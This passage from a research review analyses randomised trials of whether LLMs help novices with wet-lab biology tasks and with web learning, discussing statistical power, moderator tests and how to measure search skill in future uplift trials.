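| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five controls and four people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The pooled estimate across tasks is a success rate about 1.4 times as high with LLMs, but it is uncertain enough to allow for a moderate loss or a large gain.

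Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. The AI arm had a success rate 13.6 percentage points higher (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test) and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

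Few people had expected so little uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 77 people made before they knew the results. The median forecast was that 12% of controls and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% for controls and 40% for the AI arm, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but knowing virology well does not seem to help much in predicting what a beginner can do in eight weeks.

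### How the researchers tested for moderators

The researchers tested for moderators only on cell culture, where 95 of the 153 participants succeeded, because too few people completed the later tasks. They used the regression from the first section, replacing expertise with the trait and the score with the log odds of success. The interaction, d, then corresponds to a ratio of odds ratios: the AI's odds ratio for someone one standard deviation above average on the trait, divided by its odds ratio for someone at the average. A ratio of 1 means the trait makes no difference to the uplift, and a ratio below 1 means people with more of the trait gain less from AI.

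The likelihood ratio test compares this model with one that leaves out d. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to what actually happened, meaning exactly who succeeded and who failed. Adding d can only raise the likelihood, because the larger model can always set d to zero and match the smaller one. The test therefore asks whether the likelihood rises by more than chance would produce:

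χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood with d − log-likelihood without d)

If the trait does not affect the uplift, χ² exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off, about 5% of the time. For prior LLM experience χ² was 2.43, so the results were e^(2.43/2) = 3.4 times as probable under the model with d as under the model without it. Chance alone would produce a χ² at least that large 12% of the time (P = 0.12).

The first two columns of figures below show how strongly each trait predicted success in each arm, as an odds ratio per standard deviation of the trait.

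| Trait | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior LLM experience | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

The researchers specified the first three tests in a statistical analysis plan, which they registered after the trial had started but before they learned who was in which arm. They later added the YouTube test and the analyses of how heavily people used the LLMs. They call all of these tests exploratory.

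Reasoning predicted success about equally well in the two arms, with odds ratios of 1.95 for internet only and 1.84 for AI. The association was significant in the internet-only arm (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075), because the AI arm's estimate is slightly less precise. Concluding from these P values that AI makes up for weaker reasoning would be the error that Gelman and Stern warned about. Hong and colleagues avoid it by testing the difference directly (P = 0.90). Over both arms together, reasoning was the only trait that clearly predicted success (odds ratio 1.91, P = 0.003).

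### Why the null results are weak evidence

All four ratios in the table are below 1, which weakly suggests that people with more of each trait gained less from AI. Some of the implied differences are large. If the average participant had their arm's overall success rate, the estimates for biology experience imply that AI raised success from about 51% to 73% among people one standard deviation below average, and from about 60% to 64% among those one standard deviation above. A difference that large would matter a lot if it were real, but the trial could not distinguish it from chance.

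Based on the interval for biology experience, the trial had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true ratio was below about 0.37 or above about 2.7. Cell culture's overall odds ratio for AI was 1.8, so at a ratio of 0.37 the AI would multiply the odds of success nearly fivefold for less experienced participants and lower them for more experienced ones. The trial would probably have missed a smaller difference between the groups. It had barely enough people to detect the average uplift on this task, and detecting an interaction usually takes several times as many.

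The participants also differed very little in biology experience. The researchers scored experience out of 30, with up to 6 points for each of the five tasks, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less. The mean was 4.4 in the control arm and 5.0 in the AI arm, and about half of those points came from pipetting. For cell culture, the task in the moderator tests, the average was about half a point and the median was zero. The test therefore mostly compared people who had handled a pipette with people who had not.

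A trained biologist might score 25 or more, over four standard deviations above the average participant. Extending the estimate that far would imply that AI cuts an expert's odds of success to about a third, which this evidence is too weak to support. The researchers also recorded what participants had studied, and the sample was split about evenly between biological subjects and other fields. The paper does not report a test comparing these groups, which would have been better balanced, though field of study reflects knowledge more than practice.

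The timing of the measurements is another problem. Participants filled in the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the AI arm had already been working with LLMs for a few days, which could have changed how they described their earlier experience. The two arms differed little on the surveys. On a five-point scale of how useful and easy to use people considered LLMs, controls averaged 3.9 and the AI arm 3.8. The averages were also close for confidence in one's own abilities (3.8 against 3.9 out of 5) and perfectionism (24.7 against 23.9 out of 40). But the LLM scale measures attitudes, and none of the published scales measures how well people prompt an LLM or search the web.

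The reasoning test, in which people complete visual patterns, came at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. The 26 who did not probably include most of the people who left early or missed too many sessions, so we can learn little from the result about participants who gave up. Eight weeks with a chatbot are unlikely to have changed anyone's score. Those who took the test averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population, so the trial did not include many people with weak reasoning.

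YouTube searches are the trial's closest measure of searching, but they are the hardest of the four measures to interpret. The researchers counted them during the trial, when the LLM could already have changed how often people searched. A control participant may search YouTube often because it is the best way to learn a technique, while someone in the AI arm may do so only after the model's instructions have failed. Heavy YouTube users in the two arms would then be different kinds of people. The count also depends on attendance, because people who come less often search less. The main analysis treats the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures on anything they had not yet completed, which could make searching look useful even if it had no effect. Like the page counts in OpenAI's trial, the number of searches measures activity rather than skill.

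### How participants used the web and the LLMs

People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the controls, so the LLMs replaced some of their searching, as GPT-4 had done in OpenAI's trial. They spent more time with LLMs than with any single website. Yet people in both arms named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource, including any single LLM. YouTube's lead may partly reflect how the researchers counted, because the AI arm could split its answers among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no close rival. Still, video probably teaches sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. The controls had the same videos, which left the LLMs less to add.

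The trial found no clear link between how much participants used the LLMs and whether they succeeded. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. For each standard deviation of extra use per session, the odds of success in cell culture were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For images uploaded, the odds ratio was 0.95. The paper treats this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of AI use and success, but the interval for use per session is wide enough to include a strong one. Heavy use is also hard to interpret, because people may send many prompts either because the answers are good or because their own attempts keep failing.

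Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses its limits in a METR post (2026). He notes that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model diagnose a failing experiment. He adds that we need more data to know whether images help.

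Between the second and last weeks of the trial, people in the AI arm became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while controls became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both arms found the work about equally frustrating, so the AI arm was probably disappointed with the LLMs rather than with the difficulty of the tasks.

### Whether novices can judge the answers

Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices in their trial lacked the knowledge to use the models well. Experts can ask precise questions, fit a model's suggestions into their work and notice when it is wrong, whereas novices may accept a bad answer or not know what to ask next. The researchers think this may explain why AI seems to have helped trained scientists in recent demonstrations more than it helped these novices.

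The cloning task gives the idea some support. The models often recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI arm made their first requests sooner than the controls, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Apparently many of them did not catch the models' errors.

However, the trial had no experts, so it could not test the hypothesis. The demonstrations with trained scientists involved other tasks and other AI systems, and either difference could explain the better results. Recognising a model's errors does not produce a gain by itself, as the first section's example showed. If the models were poor at this task, experts might have gained no more than novices.

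In Zhang's study of written tests, by contrast, novices seem to have trusted the models too little. Both findings could be true, since people who cannot judge answers may trust them too much on one task and too little on another.

The researchers also propose that getting good help from an LLM takes more practice than a four-hour course provides, which would make AI skill the moderator instead of domain expertise. In the only test close to this idea, the estimated gain was smaller for people with more prior LLM experience. That estimate is too uncertain to count as evidence against the idea, and years of casual chatbot use may be poor preparation for laboratory work.

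### The Los Alamos pilot and the missing trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier, much smaller pilot by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with any wet-lab experience, attempted a standard three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it.

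If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least four of the seven people who succeeded in the ChatGPT group half the time. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would probably shrink any real difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that the procedure was too easy for the purpose, because most people without AI managed it. Active Site's core sequence had the opposite problem, since almost everyone failed it.

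The pilot's observations of how beginners deal with a model's mistakes are more useful than its counts. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted voice and video, but it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. This confused the volunteers, who did not know the equipment well enough to work out what to do instead. Deep research with o1 seemed to solve the problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

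The pilot could not compare people by background. The researchers do not think future studies should aim to show uplift in one population but not another. They recommend recording participants' characteristics and welcome a varied group as long as the sample is large enough.

Laboratory trials with more experienced people are still missing. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and raises only the possibility that uplift depends on what users already know. Active Site says that its method could extend to other skill levels, such as PhD students. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert uplift trials now, though he expects them to be much harder to run. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of that cost was fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would be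 cheap, but testing another skill level would mean recruiting more people.

Repeating the trial with newer models would not settle who gains more. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected about 7% of an AI arm to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That is about five people out of 77, far too few to divide by background. Including more experienced participants would create a ceiling effect, because nearly everyone who has kept cells alive for years would pass the cell-culture task with the internet alone. A trial comparing them with novices would have to measure the time taken or the number of attempts, as well as whether participants succeeded.

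## Measuring how well participants search

OpenAI counted the web pages its participants opened and Active Site counted their YouTube searches, but neither measured participants' search skill before giving half of them an LLM. Researchers who study how people look for information have compared skilled searchers with subject experts since at least 1990. Their results suggest who should gain most from an LLM, and some of their methods would suit an uplift trial.

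### Whether one skill makes up for the other

In a 1990 experiment by Marchionini, Lin and Dwiggins, computer scientists and professional online searchers looked up assigned topics in a database about hypertext. Both groups did well and beat a control group of novices. The searchers were slightly faster. They focused on wording their queries and added terms they found in the text, while the computer scientists focused on the text and used what they already knew. Either skill was enough to search well, at least in a small collection where every document was on the right subject.

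In *Web search behavior of internet experts and newbies* (2000), Hölscher and Strube found that people needed both web experience and knowledge of the topic to search the open web successfully. They first interviewed 12 established internet experts and watched them search, then used what they learned to design a second experiment with tasks about the introduction of the euro. According to an earlier summary, *Searching on the Web* (1999), that experiment crossed topic knowledge with web experience, which gave four groups. Web experience and topic knowledge each led to recognisable strategies.

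If that is right, an LLM that finds and explains sources could help anyone who lacks either skill. Invented scores out of 10 show what a trial might then find:

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, poor searchers | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Novices, good searchers | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Experts, poor searchers | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Experts, good searchers | 7 | 8 | 1 |

If each row has the same number of participants, novices gain 2.5 points on average and experts gain 2. A trial that recorded only expertise would therefore show little difference between the two groups, even though experts who search badly gain three times as much as experts who search well.

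Hölscher and Strube's participants used the search engines of the late 1990s, which were much worse at guessing what a person meant. Search skill may therefore matter less today for finding pages, though it probably still matters for judging them. Corritore, Wiedenbeck and Jenkins studied that second part with nurses, who looked up information about osteoporosis for *Patterns of Information Seeking on the Web* (2003). The nurses also formed four groups:

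- Nurses with neither skill skimmed many pages and hardly evaluated them.
- Those who knew about osteoporosis but not the web also skimmed, but they checked what they read against their own knowledge.
- Those who knew the web but not osteoporosis mixed skimming with following some trails further, and tried to judge pages by general criteria.
- Those with both skills followed long trails of links and used the most varied and sophisticated criteria.

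General criteria, such as who published a page, seem to partly substitute for knowing the subject. The study was qualitative, so we can't tell from it how many more correct answers the nurses with both skills would have found.

### Ratings, scales and knowledge tests

Researchers have at least five ways to measure search skill. The items below are illustrations.

| Instrument | Sample item or formula |
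|---|---|
| Self-rating or frequency of use | "How good are you at finding information online, from 1 to 5?" |
| Search self-efficacy scale | "How confident are you that you could write a query that finds what you need?", plus a dozen or more similar items |
| Knowledge test of web terms | "How well do you understand the word 'phishing', from 1 to 5?" |
| Timed pre-test | Number of questions with known answers that a person gets right within the time limit |
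| Search logs | Queries that revise the previous query ÷ all queries |

Self-ratings can mislead because people judge themselves by different standards. Hargittai and Shafer (2006), in *Differences in Actual and Perceived Online Skills*, compared adults' ratings of their own online skill with their actual performance. Men and women did not differ greatly in ability, but women rated themselves significantly lower. If women's ratings averaged half a standard deviation below those of equally skilled men, splitting the sample at the median rating would label about 60% of the men and 40% of the women good searchers. If men then gained less from AI for a reason unrelated to search skill, the trial would seem to show that good searchers gain less.

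Experts and novices may differ in the same way. A biologist who compares herself with her colleagues could give herself a 3, while a weaker searcher who compares himself with his classmates gives himself a 4.

Asking how often people use the web or how long they have used it avoids some of this, but it measures practice, which may not bring skill. In *Web search strategies*, 80 people with different amounts of web experience did four tasks. The experienced ones used different strategies, but there were almost no significant differences in performance. The study could have missed a real difference, because if the 80 people divided evenly into two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.63 standard deviations or more. But frequency of use is an even less promising measure now that nearly every likely participant is online every day.

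Self-efficacy scales measure how confident people are that they can do something. They usually have high reliability, which is how consistently an instrument measures whatever it measures. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Learning Lab's *Web User Self-Efficacy Scale (WUSE)* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94 for a 20-item scale of confidence in using the web, and 0.78 to 0.85 for its questions on finding information. Twenty items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.93. A high alpha means that people answer the items consistently, but they can do that out of general confidence, whether or not they search well.

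There is much less evidence that these scales predict search success. Mahmood (2017), in *Reliability and validity of self-efficacy scales assessing students' information literacy skills*, reviewed 22 scales. Their alphas were high, but the most common validity check was to have experts read and approve the items, which can't show whether high scorers find more answers. Brennan, Kelly and Zhang (2016), in *Factor Analysis of a Search Self-Efficacy Scale*, analysed 327 responses to a 14-item scale that they had been using to measure search experience. They note that researchers often write their own questions because no valid and reliable measure exists.

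A recent result shows how far reliability and prediction can come apart. Urgo, Arguello and Capra (2026) asked people who had been learning by searching how well they had planned, monitored and adapted their work. The questionnaire's reliability was at least 0.87. The answers did not correlate with normalised learning gain, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

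Several of the questionnaire's scales correlated with people's other perceptions of the task, both before and after it. So people were consistent in how they thought they had done, but their opinions were a poor indicator of how much they had learned.

Knowledge tests cover things that skilled users tend to know. Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist who studies internet use, developed an index in which people rate their understanding of web terms. She had compared survey answers with performance on real web tasks and found that the knowledge items predicted performance better than people's ratings of their own skill. Hargittai and Hsieh (2012), in *Succinct survey measures of web-use skills*, used five data sets to see how the original index held up over time and how shortened versions compared with it. A short version takes a minute or two, which suits a trial whose participants already have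 a lot to do. It relies on honest answers, though researchers can add an invented term to catch people who claim to know everything. It also measures general familiarity with the web rather than search skill, so a person can know what phishing is and still search badly.

Education and job title are worse proxies for search skill than any of these measures. Corritore and colleagues' participants were all nurses, but their web expertise varied enough to divide them into separate groups. Suppose 60% of PhDs and 40% of students in a trial search well, good searchers gain 1 point less from AI than poor ones, and expertise has no effect of its own. The PhDs would then gain only 0.2 points less than the students. Detecting that difference would take 25 times as many participants as comparing good and poor searchers directly, and the researchers would probably attribute it to knowledge of biology.

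### Timed tests and search logs

The only direct way to measure a skill is to test it, as *Measuring Digital Skills* argues. Researchers can test search skill by giving people questions with known answers to solve within a time limit and without AI. The formula for alpha also gives the reliability of such a test if k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between scores on them. If r is 0.25, a test with four questions has a reliability of 0.57, one with eight 0.73 and one with twelve 0.80.

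The choice of questions matters as much as their number. *Differences between novice and experienced users in searching information* compared students, classified by self-reported web experience and a proficiency test, on three 13-minute assignments. The experienced users were faster and more successful at finding the right website with a search engine, but no better at finding information within a site. A pre-test that starts everyone on a given website would therefore probably miss skill at finding the right site. That skill may matter most for uplift if Zhang is right that LLMs help less once people have the source.

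Search logs record what people do instead of what they believe about themselves. The simplest measures, such as pages opened or queries per question, are hard to interpret, as OpenAI's page counts were. How a person rewrites a query is probably more informative. In Marchionini and his colleagues' study, professional searchers added words they had found in the text to their queries. A researcher could therefore count the share of revised queries that contain a term that appears on a page the person has just opened but not in the question.

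Logs also reflect domain expertise, which is a second problem. White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, analysed the web searches of experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science over a long period. The experts searched differently, and the researchers built a model that predicts expertise from search behaviour. If a person's searches on a biology task also reflect how much biology they know, those searches can't cleanly measure search skill. Search skill therefore has to be measured on topics where biologists have no advantage.

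In *Information Seeking on the World Wide Web*, Hölscher also tested parts of the search process separately. Participants first completed simulated search steps in a questionnaire, then did real searches while software recorded the pages they visited and an observer took notes. An uplift trial could use the questionnaire method cheaply, for example by showing people a page of search results and asking which result they would open and why.

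### Counting searches during the trial

Even a good measure from the logs is misleading if researchers collect it after giving people an LLM, because AI reduces searching. In a hypothetical study of 200 participants, each arm has 50 good searchers and 50 poor ones. AI raises everyone's score by exactly 1 point, so search skill has no effect on the uplift. In the internet-only arm, all the good searchers run more than 20 searches and all the poor ones run fewer. In the AI arm, most people ask the model instead, and only 10 good searchers and 10 poor ones run more than 20.

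| | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good searchers | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Poor searchers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| People who ran more than 20 searches | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| People who ran 20 searches or fewer | 4 | 6 | 2 |

When participants are grouped by search count, heavy searchers appear to gain nothing from AI and light searchers appear to gain 2 points, although everyone actually gained 1. The heavy searchers in the control arm are all good searchers, while those in the AI arm are half good and half poor. The AI arm's heavy searchers therefore average (7 + 5)/2 = 6, the same as those in the control arm.

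Dividing each arm at its own median number of searches would not fix this, because the heavier half of the AI arm would still be a mixture. Adjusting the pooled effect for the number of searches overstates it. The uplift is 0 for the 70 heavy searchers and 2 for the 130 light ones, so the weighted average is 1.3 points instead of 1.

This error is easy to believe because it matches the prediction that good searchers gain less from AI. It can also be larger than in the example. If people in the AI arm kept searching because the model hadn't helped them, they would score below 6, and AI would appear to harm heavy searchers.

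Researchers can safely use counts from the internet-only arm to check whether people who did well on a pre-test also searched effectively in the trial, because AI has not changed those counts.

### A trial with four groups

A better trial would measure search skill before assigning participants to groups. The pre-test could have eight questions of five minutes each, on topics such as local history, transport rules or sports records. Neutral topics like these make the test less likely to prompt people to think of themselves as experts or novices before the trial. Good questions have one accepted answer, which people can't find by pasting the question into a search engine. One might require a technical word that the question doesn't contain, and another might have two prominent sources that disagree. Researchers should try the questions on a few dozen people first and drop any that nearly everyone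 gets right or wrong. During the test they should supervise participants and block AI tools, including the summaries in search results, so that scores reflect search skill rather than chatbot use.

Researchers would measure expertise separately, with a short test of the relevant biology and a record of laboratory experience. They would then recruit equal numbers of novices who search badly, novices who search well, experts who search badly and experts who search well, using a cut-off fixed in advance from the pilot. If they took whoever volunteered, most experts might be good searchers and most novices poor ones, which would make it hard to separate the effects of the two traits.

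If a study has 80 good and 20 poor searchers among 100 experts, and 20 good and 80 poor searchers among 100 novices, its estimate of how search skill changes uplift has a standard error 25% larger than with 50 people in each of the four groups. Matching the precision of the balanced study would take 56% more participants, or about 313 instead of 200.

Screening is probably cheaper. If one in five experts searches badly, researchers would have to test about 250 to find 50 who do, which is 150 more than they need. At 40 minutes each and the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its experts, the extra tests would cost about $10,000. Adding 56 experts to the full trial instead, at three hours each plus the pre-test, would cost about twice that. The harder part would be finding 250 PhD biologists willing to take a search test when most would not get into the trial.

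Within each of the four groups, chance would then decide who gets the LLM. The analysis extends the regression from the first section:

score = a + b × AI + c × expert + d × (AI × expert) + e × search + f × (AI × search)

Here "search" is the pre-test score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient f is the change in uplift for each additional standard deviation of search skill among people with the same expertise, and d is the difference in uplift between experts and novices who search equally well. Leaving search skill out would distort d. If f is −0.5 and experts search 0.6 standard deviations better than novices on average, d would be −0.3 points in a regression without the search terms, even if expertise itself made no difference.

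Researchers should use the four groups only for recruitment and assignment, and use each person's actual pre-test score in the regression. If scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median loses about 36% of the information about f, so the trial would need 57% more people for the same precision. To test the pattern in the invented table above, where the experts who search well gain least, researchers would also add the terms "expert × search" and "AI × expert × search". Estimating these terms requires still larger samples, so they are better treated as exploratory.

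Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, as earlier for OpenAI's trial, a trial needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an f of 0.5 points in either direction. Using a pre-test with a reliability of 0.73 raises that to about 690, because errors in the pre-test score weaken the measured relationship. But the pre-test also helps explain why people in the same arm score differently, which reduces the number needed. If search skill and expertise together account for a quarter of the variation in scores, the number falls to about 520. That is five times the size of OpenAI's trial, though a crossover trial could need fewer people.

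A short test of AI skill could also go into the regression as a third score, instead of splitting participants into eight groups. It would be harder to run fairly, because a test that has people use an LLM gives the control arm practice with one. As with expertise, researchers could not conclude from f that search skill causes the difference in uplift unless they also randomly assigned training in search.

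## Who gains from AI over search outside biology

None of the biology trials tested participants' search skill or AI skill before giving them an LLM. Several randomised trials in other fields, most of them from 2026, recorded what people knew or how well they thought they could use AI. In the trial closest to this report's question, students who were confident in using AI gained most, while prior knowledge made no clear difference. In workplace studies, AI helped novices most in customer support, but among small-business owners it helped the stronger performers and seems to have harmed the weaker ones.

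In most of the randomised trials, the AI group had to use a chatbot instead of a search engine, so these trials measure the effect of replacing search with a chatbot. People in the AI arm of a biology trial, by contrast, have both tools.

### Two self-study trials with opposite results

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how LLMs work, studying for at least three hours a day for three days. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use only the free version of ChatGPT and others to use anything except LLMs, such as textbooks, YouTube, online articles and other people. Students took an exam before and after studying, and could bring one page of notes to the second.

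Before the assignment, students also rated their own "AI interaction competence", which covers writing clear prompts, checking the output and refining it over several exchanges. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but students who rated themselves high gained a lot, while those who rated themselves low gained little or even did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gain.

The design suits the question because the researchers recorded students' prompting skill before assignment and planned to analyse it with interaction terms. But the students were studying LLMs, and the exam covered prompting. Students who prompt well may have understood the subject better to begin with, or known what to ask about, so the skill rating may partly measure domain expertise. Repeating the trial with accounting or geology would help separate prompting skill from domain expertise.

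The finding about prior knowledge is weaker than it sounds. If the groups are equal and half of each is well prepared, a trial of 179 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in uplift of about 0.84 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. That difference is larger than the average benefit of AI in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments described earlier. Anand and Idan also classed anyone who got at least 8 of the 15 questions right as advanced. Two to four of the questions covered things that most ChatGPT users would know, so a student could qualify with as few as four right answers out of eleven on the technical material.

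Novices with ChatGPT were split further into four groups, three of which got something extra: another hour of study a day, permission to work together, or a roadmap of topics in a sensible order. Few novices therefore studied under the same conditions as the advanced students. The roadmap made scores less uneven. Perhaps people who use ChatGPT well do so partly because they have an idea of what to ask next, which a list of topics can supply.

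Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, found that people learned less with ChatGPT than with Google. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them study nutrition and meal planning for eight days, using one of the two tools for at least 10 minutes a day. Google users had to add "-ai" to every query to remove the AI summary, and the researchers checked their screenshots. Participants took a knowledge test beforehand and another at the end, with nine multiple-choice and four open questions.

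The ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially on questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Mittal and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT tended to give finished products instead of principles, and that users let it choose the information and explored less.

The Texas students had at least nine hours, many of them were keen on the subject, and they could use a page of notes in the exam. Mittal and colleagues required only 80 minutes with the tool in total. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Both trials tested what people had learned, whereas biology uplift trials grade what people produce while using the model, so a novice can succeed in them without understanding the answer.

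### Wrong answers that look right

Bink, Risius and colleagues (*Can You Tell Me?*, 2026) studied what happens when the AI is wrong. They gave each of 261 people one yes-or-no health question, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical evidence. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview above the results. A third had the overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but would not answer the question. The researchers made the overview give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

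| | Search results only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

People with the overview had about a quarter of the odds of answering correctly that people without it had (odds ratio 0.26), after adjustment for the question and for familiarity with it. The overview was deliberately wrong, so this measures how readily people believe an overview, not how often real ones mislead. Both groups were about equally confident, which suggests that the people it misled did not suspect it was wrong.

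Participants rated their familiarity with the topic beforehand, and familiarity did not predict correct answers (p = 0.88). The regression did not test whether familiarity protects people against a wrong overview, because it had no interaction term between familiarity and the overview. Participants also knew little about the topics, with average familiarity between 1.8 and 3.1 out of 7. The estimate is imprecise too, since someone three points more familiar could have had anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly.

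Which question people answered affected their accuracy far more than familiarity did. Across all three groups, 89% of people correctly said that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 42% and 33% were right about the two treatments that don't work. About twice as many search snippets contained only a "yes" as only a "no", so ordinary search could mislead people too.

The group with the coach scored 52.2%, which was 13.7 points below the search-only group and only 9 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, above the group with the overview alone. The researchers say the coach group "matched baseline levels" because its difference from the search-only group was not significant after correction. That reading comes close to the mistake Gelman and Stern described. The coach may have helped, but the trial was too small to show whether it did.

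*Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested a way to change how people search without AI. In the study, 170 people answered a health question using either plain search results or results with a sidebar of pre-written tips, such as adding "systematic review" to a query. People with the tips submitted 75% more queries and opened about twice as many results, but they were about as accurate as people without them (73.0% against 73.2%).

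On three of the six questions, every control participant answered correctly, so the tips could only lower the score. On the harder questions, the tips helped slightly. With roughly 14 people per question in each group, either difference could be due to chance. This comparison is the closest these trials come to randomly assigning search training, and it suggests that people can search more without searching better.

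An older shopping experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), found that people using LLM-based search did well on both speed and accuracy. Their times varied less than those of people using traditional search, but their accuracy varied more, mostly because of one item that the researchers designed to be difficult. Averaging over easy and hard items would hide the effect of difficulty, much as pooling results across people hides differences between them.

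### Chat without a list of options

Allu and Kagan (2026) did test an interaction, in a trial of event tickets. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, 362 people from New York and New Jersey searched a catalogue of about 4,000 events and picked the one they most wanted to attend. One group used menus and a text box, as on a ticketing website. Another used only an AI chat that drew on the same catalogue, and a third had both. To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers asked whether they would prefer the ticket or various sums of cash. One participant in 20 received the ticket or cash they had chosen, so the answers had real consequences.

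People valued the event they chose at $27.93 on average with menus, $24.97 with chat and $30.44 with both. Only the difference between chat and both was significant. The differences depended on whether people had a particular event in mind. Among the 35% who did not, people with chat valued their choice $15.89 less than people with menus and $21.14 less than people with both. For everyone else, the differences were not significant.

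Here the people with the least idea of what to look for did worst with chat. One would expect the opposite if an LLM mainly makes up for missing vocabulary. Chat users had to think of kinds of event themselves because they could not see which ones existed. They searched an average of 1.1 of the three main categories, compared with 1.9 for menu users, and asked for things the catalogue did not contain about twice as often.

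After adjustment, chat users valued their events $4.20 less than menu users overall. If chat users with no event in mind valued theirs $15.89 less, the rest must have valued theirs about $2 more. The difference of about $18 between these two effects is roughly 2.4 standard errors, calculated from the published figures, so it is probably not due to chance. But the researchers asked people about their intentions after the search, so the tool may have influenced the answers. For example, someone who had to type a request into a chat box may remember having had a definite event in mind.

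The newest of the three models in the trial did no better than one released almost a year earlier, perhaps because every model received the same search results and only wrote the accompanying text.

Among people who had both tools, 51% used only the menus, and the group did no worse than people who had menus alone. This group is the closest equivalent to the AI arm of a biology trial, where people can also ignore the model.

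### Trials large enough to compare people

A trial with a few hundred participants can rarely measure an interaction, but some trials outside biology are much larger. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,858 participants. They first said what they believed about true and false claims on immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these issues with a chatbot or a search engine and answered again. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with either tool.

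People who started out badly informed may still have gained more from one tool than the other. If half the participants were better informed than the rest, a sample of this size could detect a difference in uplift as small as about 0.2 standard deviations, a quarter of the smallest difference Anand and Idan's trial could detect. The researchers could test this using the beliefs they recorded at the start.

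Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot, BallotBot, with California voters before the November 2024 referendums. The control group used a digital voter guide instead of web search, and BallotBot also drew on the official guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. The less-informed users also found it easier to get information, though this reflects how the task felt rather than how well they did it.

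BallotBot helped even though both groups had the same kind of source, so an LLM can be useful for more than finding documents. By contrast, LLMs did not help in Zhang's virology task that came with its key paper.

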